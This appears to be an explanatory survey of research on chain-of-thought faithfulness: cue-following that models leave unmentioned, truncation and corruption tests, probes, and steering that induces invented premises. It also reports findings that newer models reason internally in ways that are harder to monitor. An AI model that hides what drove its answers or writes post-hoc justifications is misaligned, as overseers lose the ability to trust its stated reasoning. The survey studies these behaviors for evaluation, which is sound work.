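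Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the usual score counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it may describe part of that computation correctly but leave out the cue. To test this, they drew 128 replies per question and calculated the chance of finding at least one admission among several replies. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, that chance reached nearly 90 percent with 16 replies when the cue was the professor. With the other two cues, an answer in the metadata and black squares beside the answers, the chance hardly rose for the small models as the number of replies increased.

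The 90 percent figure is compatible with a low rate of admission per reply. A model that admits the cue in 13 percent of its replies has about an 89 percent chance of admitting it at least once in 16 tries. The result shows that the model can report the cue, but a benchmark normally collects one reply, and that reply usually won't mention it.

METR objected that the usual cues are too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it doesn't have to mention it. METR wrote 131 clues, some of which took work to use, such as counting the characters in a string and adding 4,002. It paired them with math problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

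METR judged the replies by two standards. The strict one required the model to acknowledge that it used a clue, while the relaxed one required only that it write out the main steps of working out the clue, even if it gave a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. The models did not reliably meet the strict standard, even on hard clues, but they almost never failed the relaxed one. METR found three plausibly unfaithful replies among the 21,272 in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue.

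METR obtained these replies with an unusual prompt that pressed the models to use the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time. The larger difficulty for multiple-choice tests is that a model can follow a cue toward a letter without working anything out. All three clues that METR copied from Anthropic were this easy to use, and models often fail to mention such clues. METR's result is good evidence that long hidden calculations are rare, but much weaker evidence that a model will admit it picked A because a professor did.

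METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue, and o3 detected 99.3 percent of the cases in which the model had used one. But these problems were too hard for the model to solve, so its reasoning was unlikely to contain a real solution. Clue use may be harder to detect when the reasoning looks like an ordinary mistake, such as an argument that two changes of 20 percent cancel out.

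### Did the cue fix the answer or bend the reasoning?

When the model answers 150 dollars without mentioning the professor, it may have settled on that answer at once because of the cue and then written an argument to fit. Or it may have begun without an answer, and the professor's opinion made it slightly more likely to reason that the changes cancel out, which led to 150. The explanation omits a cause of the answer in both cases, but it is post-hoc reasoning only in the first.

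Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether text written under a cue still affects the model's answer when the cue is absent. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's wrong opinion raised the share of answers matching it by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one explanation that supported the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They cut it off after each sentence, pasted each fragment into a prompt without the cue, and had the model continue it 100 times.

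The longer the fragment, the more often the model gave the cued answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The cue also made the model 30 percent less likely to write "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the cue slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check.

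The experiment shows that the explanation can lead a model to the wrong answer even without the cue. It doesn't rule out that the model already had an answer when it began to write. A model that had settled on 150 in advance might still write an argument that persuades a reader step by step.

Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes by combining prompts and explanations that did not belong together. Invented figures for the coat question show how this works. Each cell gives the probability that the model answers 150:

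| | Reasoning written without the cue | Reasoning written under the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with the cue | 0.30 | 0.85 |

direct effect = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25

indirect effect = 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55

The direct effect is the cue's effect on the answer when the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is the effect of the changed reasoning without the cue. Zaman and Srivastava averaged both over many questions on which the model had not mentioned the cue. With the professor cue, the two effects were often similar in size. When the metadata stated the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, as expected if the cue fixed the answer. When black squares marked the answers, the indirect effect was larger, which fits better with the cue changing the answer by distorting the reasoning.

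Most of these models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the pattern was less consistent in the larger ones. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning written under the metadata cue made the cued answer less likely. The judge that decided whether an explanation mentioned the cue caught only 31 percent of the true mentions, so some explanations labeled "silent" did mention it. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on explanations that contained no words from the cue and reached the same conclusions.

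*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the answer is fixed before the model reasons. In 100 examples, adding a cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the outcome. This also happened in the 37 examples where the model had already favored the cued answer. The usual test discards such cases because the cue doesn't change the answer, so it misses this effect on the reasoning.

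Sometimes the explanation itself shows whether the answer or the reasoning came first. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude for following wrong hints until it did so more than 99 percent of the time. In most of the test settings, Claude admitted following the hints in less than 2 percent of its explanations. In some explanations, it reasoned to the correct answer and then switched to the hinted one without giving a reason. That reasoning cannot have produced the hinted answer, because it supported a different one, but few explanations contradict their answers this clearly.

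To decide between the two accounts, an evaluator can leave the professor's opinion in the prompt and ask the model to answer without writing any reasoning first. If the model answers 150, the cue was enough to produce that answer, and the argument it gave earlier was probably post hoc. If it answers 144 and reaches 150 only when it reasons first, the written reasoning changed its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava ran a similar test. They kept the cue, replaced the explanation with three dots and asked for the answer. For the two larger models, the answer changed in up to 72 percent of the silent cases with black squares, so the cue alone had not been enough where it changed. With the metadata cue, the answer almost never changed, except for Qwen3-32B on one benchmark. Each account therefore seems true of some cases. A cue that states the answer outright tends to determine the model's answer by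 itself, while a pattern that the model has to notice more often affects the answer through the reasoning.

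## Cutting or altering the written reasoning

Replacing an explanation with three dots is one of several ways to find out whether an answer depends on the text before it. None of them needs a planted cue, so an evaluator can use them on ordinary benchmark questions. Suppose a model explains the coat question like this:

> Twenty percent of 150 is 30. The raised price is therefore 180 dollars. Twenty percent of 180 is 36. That leaves 144 dollars, so the answer is B.

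An evaluator can have the model answer without an explanation and compare that answer with the one it gives after reasoning. The evaluator can also cut the explanation off after the first or second sentence and make the model choose a letter immediately, which produces a forced answer. Changing a number in the reasoning, such as 180 to 195, and letting the model continue shows whether the error carries through to the final answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots gives the model extra token positions for computation without any written steps to read.

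Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model, now several generations out of date, and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 explanations per question, averaging four sentences each.

### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues cut each explanation after every sentence and checked whether the forced answer matched the answer after the full text. Take some invented results for four-sentence explanations:

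| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full text | 40% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

These points form a curve that rises from left to right. A simple way to find the area under it is to divide it into four strips, each a quarter of the total width, and multiply the width by the average height of each strip:

area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.65 + 0.90 + 1.00) = 0.75

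area over the curve = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25

A model that always gives its final answer from the start scores 0. The highest realistic score is well below 1, because a model that guesses among four options until the last sentence will still match its final answer a quarter of the time. Such a model would score about 0.66 on a four-sentence explanation. Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for each length of explanation, then averaged the results, giving more weight to common lengths. The measure is still in use, for example in *CASE* (2026), which treats a high value as a sign that the model depends on the complete text.

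| Benchmark | Area over the curve, text cut | Area over the curve, mistake added | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
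| ARC, harder set | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC, easier set | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, whose questions resemble the coat problem, but less than 10 percent of the time on the three science sets with the lowest rates.

The measure had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA ranked second although reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, and HellaSwag tied with MMLU although reasoning lowered accuracy. Written reasoning can evidently change a model's answer without making it more likely to be correct.

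### Mistakes, dots and paraphrases

Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the original model then continued from there. The correct answer to one question was 24 percent of 30 percent, or 7.2 percent. After the second model changed the 24 to 20, the original model calculated 6 percent, which was not an option. It chose 4.67 percent, although 7.2 percent was slightly nearer.

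This test has a weakness in the multiple-choice format. If the error in the coat explanation changes the raised price to 170 dollars, the calculation ends at 136, and the nearest option is still 144. The model would answer B and appear to have ignored the error. Changing the price to 195 works better, because 195 less 20 percent is exactly 156, which is option C.

Replacing the explanation with dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight benchmarks, so extra computation could not explain the gains from reasoning. That result no longer holds for every model, since Greenblatt found a clear gain from meaningless filler when testing Gemini 3 Pro. Zaman and Srivastava, who check only whether the answer changes, use three dots instead of a long row because they found this more reliable in earlier work.

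Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the exact wording carried hidden information. They had a model paraphrase the explanations without access to the question, and accuracy stayed about the same.

### Where written reasoning raises accuracy

If a model answers better when it writes out its reasoning first, the writing must have helped, through its content or the extra computation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of direct and reasoned answers from 110 papers. The average gain from reasoning was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, accuracy rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent.

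Their own experiments with 14 models had similar results. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were small or absent on ARC and several commonsense benchmarks. On MMLU, up to 95 percent of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the text or in the model's reply. Cox and colleagues' results on logical deduction and anachronisms fit this pattern.

Sprague and colleagues then tested which part of the writing helped. They had models turn a problem into a formal plan, such as a short program, and then either answer at once, work through the plan in writing before answering, or have software run it. Answering right after the plan produced only a small part of the gain on many of the benchmarks. Working through the steps produced much more, and the software usually did best. For the coat question, this suggests that setting up 150 × 1.2 × 0.8 helps less than writing down the 180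 and continuing from it.

These were ordinary models from 2024 and earlier, prompted to reason, so the gains may differ in size for reasoning models. The lack of a gain is also weak evidence of post-hoc reasoning, as the LogiQA result showed.

### When the direct and reasoned answers agree

Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, the answers given with and without reasoning agreed more often for larger models and easier sums. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

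High accuracy is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. On the easier ARC set, the large model got 96 percent right both with and without reasoning. Two sets of answers that are each wrong on 4 percent of the questions must agree on at least 92 percent of them, however the model arrived at them. The area over the curve was therefore almost guaranteed to be near zero. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) express this kind of suspicion in their title, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*.

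A model can calculate an answer, such as 144, in its layers and then calculate it again in its written reasoning. The two results agree because both methods are sound. The written reasoning may therefore be a real calculation even though the model could have answered without it.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, count it as a fault when a model gives different final answers to the same question in different settings, such as open-ended and multiple-choice versions. They found that making reasoning models skip their thinking stage increased these inconsistencies. By their standard, a model that answers 144 either way is reliable, whereas Lanham and colleagues treat the same behavior as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

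Agreement on a wrong answer can also have causes other than justifying an answer already chosen, though it looks more suspicious than agreement on a right one. A model that treats a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut as cancelling out will answer 150 dollars with or without an explanation. Option bias also produces agreement. A model that ignores the content and picks A 70 percent of the time, and each other letter 10 percent, will agree with itself on 52 percent of questions by chance.

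*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that agreement occurred mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief about the answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its belief was weak. If that holds generally, an evaluator who treats agreement as a sign of unfaithfulness will mostly pick out questions where unfaithful reasoning is less likely.

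### Guidance or justification

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues compared three kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, mostly of a type for which Sprague and colleagues had found little benefit from writing out reasoning. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their first answer after reasoning in 25 percent of cases, and reasoning models did so in 24 percent. Distilled models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, changed theirs in 65 percent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the distilled models depend heavily on the written reasoning, while for the other models it often justifies an answer they already had.

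The accuracy figures, direct and then after reasoning, complicate that conclusion:

| Model | Commonsense questions | LSAT analytical reasoning | LSAT reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 87% → 86% | 34% → 36% | 87% → 82% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 85% → 84% | 32% → 89% | 86% → 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 19% → 86% | 37% → 80% | 86% → 86% |

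The commonsense questions have five options, so the distilled model's direct score of 19 percent is no better than guessing. But the same model scored 86 percent on reading comprehension without writing any reasoning first. It probably had trouble giving a letter immediately on some benchmarks, and if so, the 65 percent overstates the effect of the reasoning itself.

Although the average for reasoning models is low, Qwen3-32B gained 57 points on analytical reasoning, so its written reasoning must have changed its answer on at least 57 percent of those questions. A model's answers can therefore depend heavily on its written reasoning for one kind of question and very little for another.

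Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the probability of the final answer after each step. It stayed nearly flat for the ordinary models on most tasks and often jumped near the end for the distilled ones. They caution that a flat probability doesn't prove justification after the fact, because the written steps may accurately describe the model's reasoning even if they don't affect the answer.

They found a similar separation between whether an explanation mentioned a planted cue and whether it influenced the answer. Some distilled models wrote explanations that never mentioned the cue but raised the probability of the cued answer step by step. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the cued answer was probable from the start, so the explanation had little influence even when it credited the cue.

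### Confidence after reasoning

A higher probability for the chosen answer after reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning was useful either. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU and recorded the probability of the chosen letter with and without written reasoning. The probability was higher with reasoning for all seven models, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

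They then kept only the questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, so that a better choice of answer could not explain the increase. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose for every model on these questions. A model that is 90 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time has an error of 0.20. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

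The likely reason is that the model predicts the letter from both the question and its own argument, so an argument for B makes B more likely to be the next token. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a model had to find the option that was not a symptom of a severe allergic reaction. Its explanation wrongly called the correct option, a slow heartbeat, a symptom. The model still chose that option, and was about 10 points more confident than when it had answered directly, even though its explanation gave no reason for the choice.

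### Easy questions and newer models

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) both indicate that newer models solve harder problems without written reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives an estimate that GPT-6 Astra can solve competition problems without written reasoning that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before.

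On an easy benchmark item, a current model may therefore have the answer before it writes any reasoning, and it will usually keep that answer because the answer is correct. Agreement on such items is almost no evidence of how the model reasons on harder ones. The comparison is more informative on questions that the model repeatedly gets wrong when it answers directly but right when it writes out its reasoning first.

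### Following a corrupted explanation

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, replaced a model's explanation with a correct one or a corrupted one. In a separate test they left the explanation alone and added a wrong suggestion to the prompt, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a false number. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy shows two very different patterns:

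| Task | Own explanation | Correct explanation | Corrupted explanation | Own explanation, wrong suggestion in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.2% | 100% | 1.8% | 74.6% |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 63.8% | 0% | 41.2% |
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 22.8% |

On GSM8K, the answer depended on the explanation, not the suggestion. On addition, the explanation made almost no difference, but the suggestion greatly lowered the score. More than 60 percent of the model's incorrect explanations of sums ended in a correct answer, as did 74 percent of GPT-4's.

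Bao and colleagues sorted 24 pairings of model and task by what affected the answer. The explanation alone affected it in 4 pairings, the instructions alone in 5, both in 10 and neither in 5. These categories depend on statistical significance and therefore on sample size. A drop of 1.7 points counted as an effect on a logic benchmark with 600 questions, while a drop of 2.5 points on another with 204 did not. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. The larger ones did not consistently come closer to relying on the explanation alone.

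The experiment behind the 1.8 percent figure shows only that GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the text it was given. It doesn't show that the model needed its explanation to solve GSM8K problems, because a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still follow reasoning that contains an error.

Lanham and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in models too. On all eight benchmarks, adding a mistake changed answers more than cutting the text did. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the model wrote a new ending to the explanation after the mistake. The remaining difference suggests that a bad explanation can make a model give a different answer from the one it would have given with no explanation.

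The opposite result is ambiguous as well. A model that still answers 144 after reading that the raised price is 195 dollars may have paid no attention to the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Combining the test with a direct answer narrows the possibilities:

| Direct answer | Answer after the false 195 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 144 | The model did not need the text, or it corrected the error |
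| 144 | 156 | The model follows the text but could have done without it |
| Another price | 156 | The model used the text and probably needed it |
| Another price | 144 | The model corrected the error as it continued writing |

Human judgments offer a partial check on such scores. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared scores, including one based on removing steps, with labels from people who had read the explanations. Of the 340 explanations labeled unfaithful, 69 percent accompanied wrong answers, where the paper argues automatic detection fails. Readers can't see inside the model either, so their labels aren't conclusive.

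### Supplying the fact a model called missing

The tests so far treat an explanation as a whole. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested one stated reason at a time. Small open models chose among several people or films from short profiles, then named a candidate they had ruled out and said what its profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again.

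In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the film whose director died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence, adapted from another film's profile, saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

Across about 380 such cases from three models, the model switched to the edited candidate in 25 cases when the sentence supplied the missing fact but not when it was irrelevant. The reverse happened in 7 cases. This difference was statistically significant. A second set of three models showed no significant difference, though that test may have been too small to detect one. A low number of switches does not by itself show that the stated reasons were empty, because a candidate can be wrong for more than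 one reason.

The clearest effect depended on which candidate's profile was changed, not on the content of the reason. In a version with six candidates, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence to different profiles. In 36 cases the choice changed only when the sentence was added to the rejected candidate's profile, and in 9 only when it was added to that of a candidate the model had not mentioned. The rejected candidate is often the runner-up, so almost any change to its profile may change the choice. An evaluator who had not tested an irrelevant sentence would have attributed some of this effect to the stated reason.

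About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. The model may have made up such a complaint to support its choice, or it may have misread the profile and based its choice on the mistake.

Even the positive result doesn't show why the models made their original choice. They gave their reasons only after choosing, and they had to decide again each time the question was repeated, so a fact that changed a later decision may not have determined the first one.

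## Reading and changing the answer inside the model before it writes

A model may already favor 144 dollars after reading the coat question, before it writes anything. The tests so far provide only indirect evidence of this, through the model's output. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for the answer there directly, and can also change it and see what the model then writes.

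At each token, every layer of a model updates a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A single number rarely means anything recognizable, but the whole list holds what the model has computed so far. A probe uses this list to predict one thing, such as whether the model will answer yes. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs.

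A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about the answer. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention such as steering. Both methods require access to the activations, so most of these experiments use small models that anyone can download.

### A probe built from two averages

Cox and colleagues tested five ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four two-option tasks. The models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement fitted a set of premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Every prompt included four solved examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The two options appeared in random order, so A sometimes meant yes and sometimes no.

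They built and tested a probe for each model and task:

1. Run the model on 500 questions. Record its activations at the final colon, just before it writes its first word, and then let it reason and answer.
2. Sort the questions by the model's final answer, yes or no, and average the activations in each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *w*.
4. Score each of 500 new questions by how closely its activations point in that direction.

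w = average activations for yes − average activations for no

score = cosine of the angle between the new activations and w

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no. Then *w* is (2, −1). A new question with activations (2.5, 1) scores 0.66, and one with (1, 2.2) scores −0.04, so the probe ranks the first question as the more likely yes.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen yes question scores higher than a randomly chosen no question. If three yes questions score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and three no questions score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the yes question scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

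The table shows the range of AUC across the five models. The last column gives the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned in writing instead of answering directly, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
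| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the model's answers almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, before the model had written anything. Gemma 2 9B was wrong on about 12 percent of the anachronism questions after reasoning, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of roughly 0.88, but the actual AUC was 0.999.

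Cox and colleagues attribute the weaker probes on logical deduction to the models working out those answers as they write. The averages for the four tasks fit this explanation, but the results for individual models fit it less well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction, 24 points, yet had the strongest probe there, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the weakest. The 2B model got only about 62 percent right with or without reasoning, and its words were sampled with some randomness, so some of its answers may have been hard to predict because they were close to guesses.

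The answer a probe can read before the model reasons is also not always the one the model would give if it had to answer at once. On anachronisms, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 75.2 to 87.0 percent, so at least 11.8 percent of its answers must have changed. But the probe for this model had an AUC of 1.000, so the later answers were already readable before the reasoning. Part of the change may come from the prompts, because the direct-answer prompt had different instructions and no reasoning in its examples. The model may also have had the relevant information but needed to write before it could use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an answer can be readable early without being the one the model currently prefers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe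 can also pick up, instead of the final answer, a word that the model is about to write.

### Removing the text and falsifying it

To check the probes, Cox and colleagues altered the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly. They replaced its reasoning with three dots and had it finish the sentence "So the best answer is:". In a separate test, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

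| Task | Answers changed, text removed | Answers changed, text falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

Replacing the written reasoning with dots changed at most 20 percent of the answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52 percent changed. That figure probably overstates how much the model depended on its reasoning, because it got 77.8 percent of the sports questions right when it answered directly. The dots themselves may have disrupted its answers.

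On questions about anachronisms, the models hardly needed their reasoning, and their answers could be read inside them before they wrote. False reasoning still changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues conclude that a model can form an answer early and still give it up when the text contradicts it. A model that makes a mistake while explaining an answer it already had may therefore switch to a different one.

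On logical deduction, removing the text changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, although its probe had an AUC of only 0.690. The model could evidently reach those answers without the text. It may have computed them in the few tokens after the dots, or the information may already have been present in a form that a difference between two averages can't capture. In both cases, a weak probe is poor evidence that the model needed to reason in writing.

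### Pushing the model toward the other answer

To find out whether the direction *w* affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + α × w

The number α sets the strength of the push. In the two-number example, the question with activations (1, 2.2) looks like a no. Adding *w* once gives (3, 1.2), which is close to the average for yes. A negative α pushes toward no. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed the model toward the wrong answer, at strengths from 2 to 20 in steps of 2.

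Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, so a changed answer alone would prove little. The researchers therefore also pushed the activations along random vectors of the same length as *w* and at right angles to it. Pushing along *w*, the probe's direction, changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random pushes affected them less.

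Strong random pushes still changed up to about half of the answers. We would expect this from a model so disrupted that it can only guess, since a guess between two options differs from the original answer half of the time. At high strengths, the models also often failed to give a usable answer, which cut most of the runs short.

These interventions are very strong. Under the published formula, a strength of 1 shifts the activations by the full distance between the average "yes" activation and the average "no" activation, and the experiment used a strength of at least 2 at every token the model wrote. The shift is also the same for every question, so it may make the model more inclined to call any sentence plausible without changing whatever it had concluded about the one it was given.

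### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

What the steered models wrote is more revealing than how often they changed their answers. All five Gemma and Qwen models had to judge whether sentences were plausible, such as one in which Lionel Messi, a soccer player, shoots a free throw, a basketball term. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and gave the correct answer. When steered toward yes at strength 8, it confabulated, writing that Messi is a basketball player and using that false premise to call the sentence plausible.

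In non-entailment cases, the premises stayed true but didn't support the conclusion. In one example, Gemma 2 2B was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and had to judge whether that statement was plausible. When steered toward "no", it correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest, then answered that the statement was implausible.

The researchers used another model, GPT-5 mini, to sort the wrong answers that steering had produced. In a random sample of 200, it found these combinations:

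| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

More than half of the texts had both faults. Their share generally rose as the push got stronger, so many of them probably reflect damage to the model's reasoning. When GPT-5 mini sorted the same 200 texts again, it gave 81.5 percent of them the same label. The categories can also be hard to tell apart. In one text labeled as confabulation, the model started from the fact that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament and concluded that Ada finished above Mel. That could as easily be a slip in reasoning as an invented premise.

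Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against the push simply damaging the model, because only a well-chosen false premise makes the argument work. This is convincing for the Messi example, but it doesn't show that the answer came first. The push may have made the model more likely to write that Messi plays basketball, and that false sentence may then have produced the answer, in which case the reasoning would not be post hoc.

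Non-entailment seems to rule this out, since text about cheap limes can't have led to the conclusion that limes are not the cheapest. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have left the reasoning alone and only changed the choice at the last moment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final sentence. If the answer still changed, the push must have worked through something earlier, either the text or the activations behind it.

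Even a cleaner version of the experiment would not show how often post-hoc reasoning occurs without intervention, because the experiment forces a model that was about to answer correctly toward an error. The model can evidently argue for an answer imposed on it, but it may seldom justify an answer already chosen when no one intervenes. The probes and the text-removal test are more direct evidence of ordinary behavior, and they suggest that early answers are common on these easy tasks.

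### Why the yes-or-no probe does not fit the coat question

Before training the probes, Cox and colleagues translated each A or B back into yes or no, so the probes predict the content of an answer rather than a preference for a letter. To see what the directions might represent, they looked up which words in the model's vocabulary each direction favored. Many of the results were gibberish, but for Gemma 2 9B they included "impossible" on the anachronism task, "wrong" on logical deduction, and "harmless" and "unsuitable" on social acceptability.

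Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect general concepts that settle the answer, rather than a stored statement such as "my answer is A". This makes the near-perfect scores on anachronisms less surprising. A model that understands a sentence about an iPhone in 1945 will probably register that something in it is impossible, which is what the question asks about. It is fair to call this a preselected answer, but it could also be considered part of understanding the sentence.

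The method also requires every question to have the same two possible answers. An evaluator can average the activations for hundreds of yes answers, but a benchmark with varied questions doesn't contain hundreds whose answer is 144 dollars. To read an early choice on an ordinary four-option question, the probe has to detect something that all questions share, such as whether the model considers a given option correct.

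### A correctness signal at the end of each option

The 2026 ICML workshop paper *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports a signal of this kind in models from three families. The signal appears in the last few tokens of each option and at the mark separating it from the next. Steering with the signal made the models invent reasoning for the option the researchers had chosen. In the coat question, this would mean strengthening the signal at "150 dollars" and getting an argument that the two price changes cancel out.

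The paper also found that post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics. This agrees with what Cox and colleagues found on logical deduction, and with the evidence that written reasoning helps most on calculations. The coat question is a short calculation, so a model might work out the answer either before it writes or as it writes.

Wong and colleagues found a similar signal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained a probe on ARC-Easy science questions to predict, from the activations at the line break after each option, whether the model would choose that option. The probe also worked on a task in which the model only had to find a color named in the question. In the middle and later layers, it ranked the chosen option first every time on that task. The color task is very easy, so it tests whether the signal carries over to other questions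 but not whether it survives hard ones.

To test whether the signal influenced the choice, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the correct content at different letters. Suppose 144 dollars is at B in the first prompt and at D in the second. Each option has a correctness score, which is the part of its activations that lies along the probe's direction. The researchers copied these scores from the first prompt into the second, letter by letter, and left the rest of the activations unchanged. This gave option B in the second prompt a high score and option D a low one, even though 144 dollars was at D.

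If these scores had fully determined the choice, the model's preference for B would have risen to its level in the first prompt. It rose about 75 percent of the way in Llama and 38 percent in Qwen3-8B. In a variant that swapped the letters but left the contents in place, the figures were 87 and 45 percent. The scores therefore affected the answer, though less in Qwen3-8B. This is stronger evidence than Wong and colleagues found just after the last option, where a signal predicted the choice but altering the signal had little effect on the letter.

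However, a correctness signal can't fully explain how models answer, because the activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it. When a model reaches the end of "150 dollars" in the coat question, it has already read the question, so it could in principle evaluate that option immediately. But if the question were "Which of these prices is the lowest?", the model could not evaluate the first option until it had read the others. If the options came before the question, it could not evaluate any of them while reading the list.

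Models can answer both kinds of question, so they must also be able to compare options after reading the whole list. The choices-only experiments support this, since models did better with the full list than when they judged each option separately. Models may still use a correctness signal where one is possible, as on the coat question, and something else on the question about the lowest price. If a probe finds no clear signal at the end of an option, the question may be one that requires comparison.

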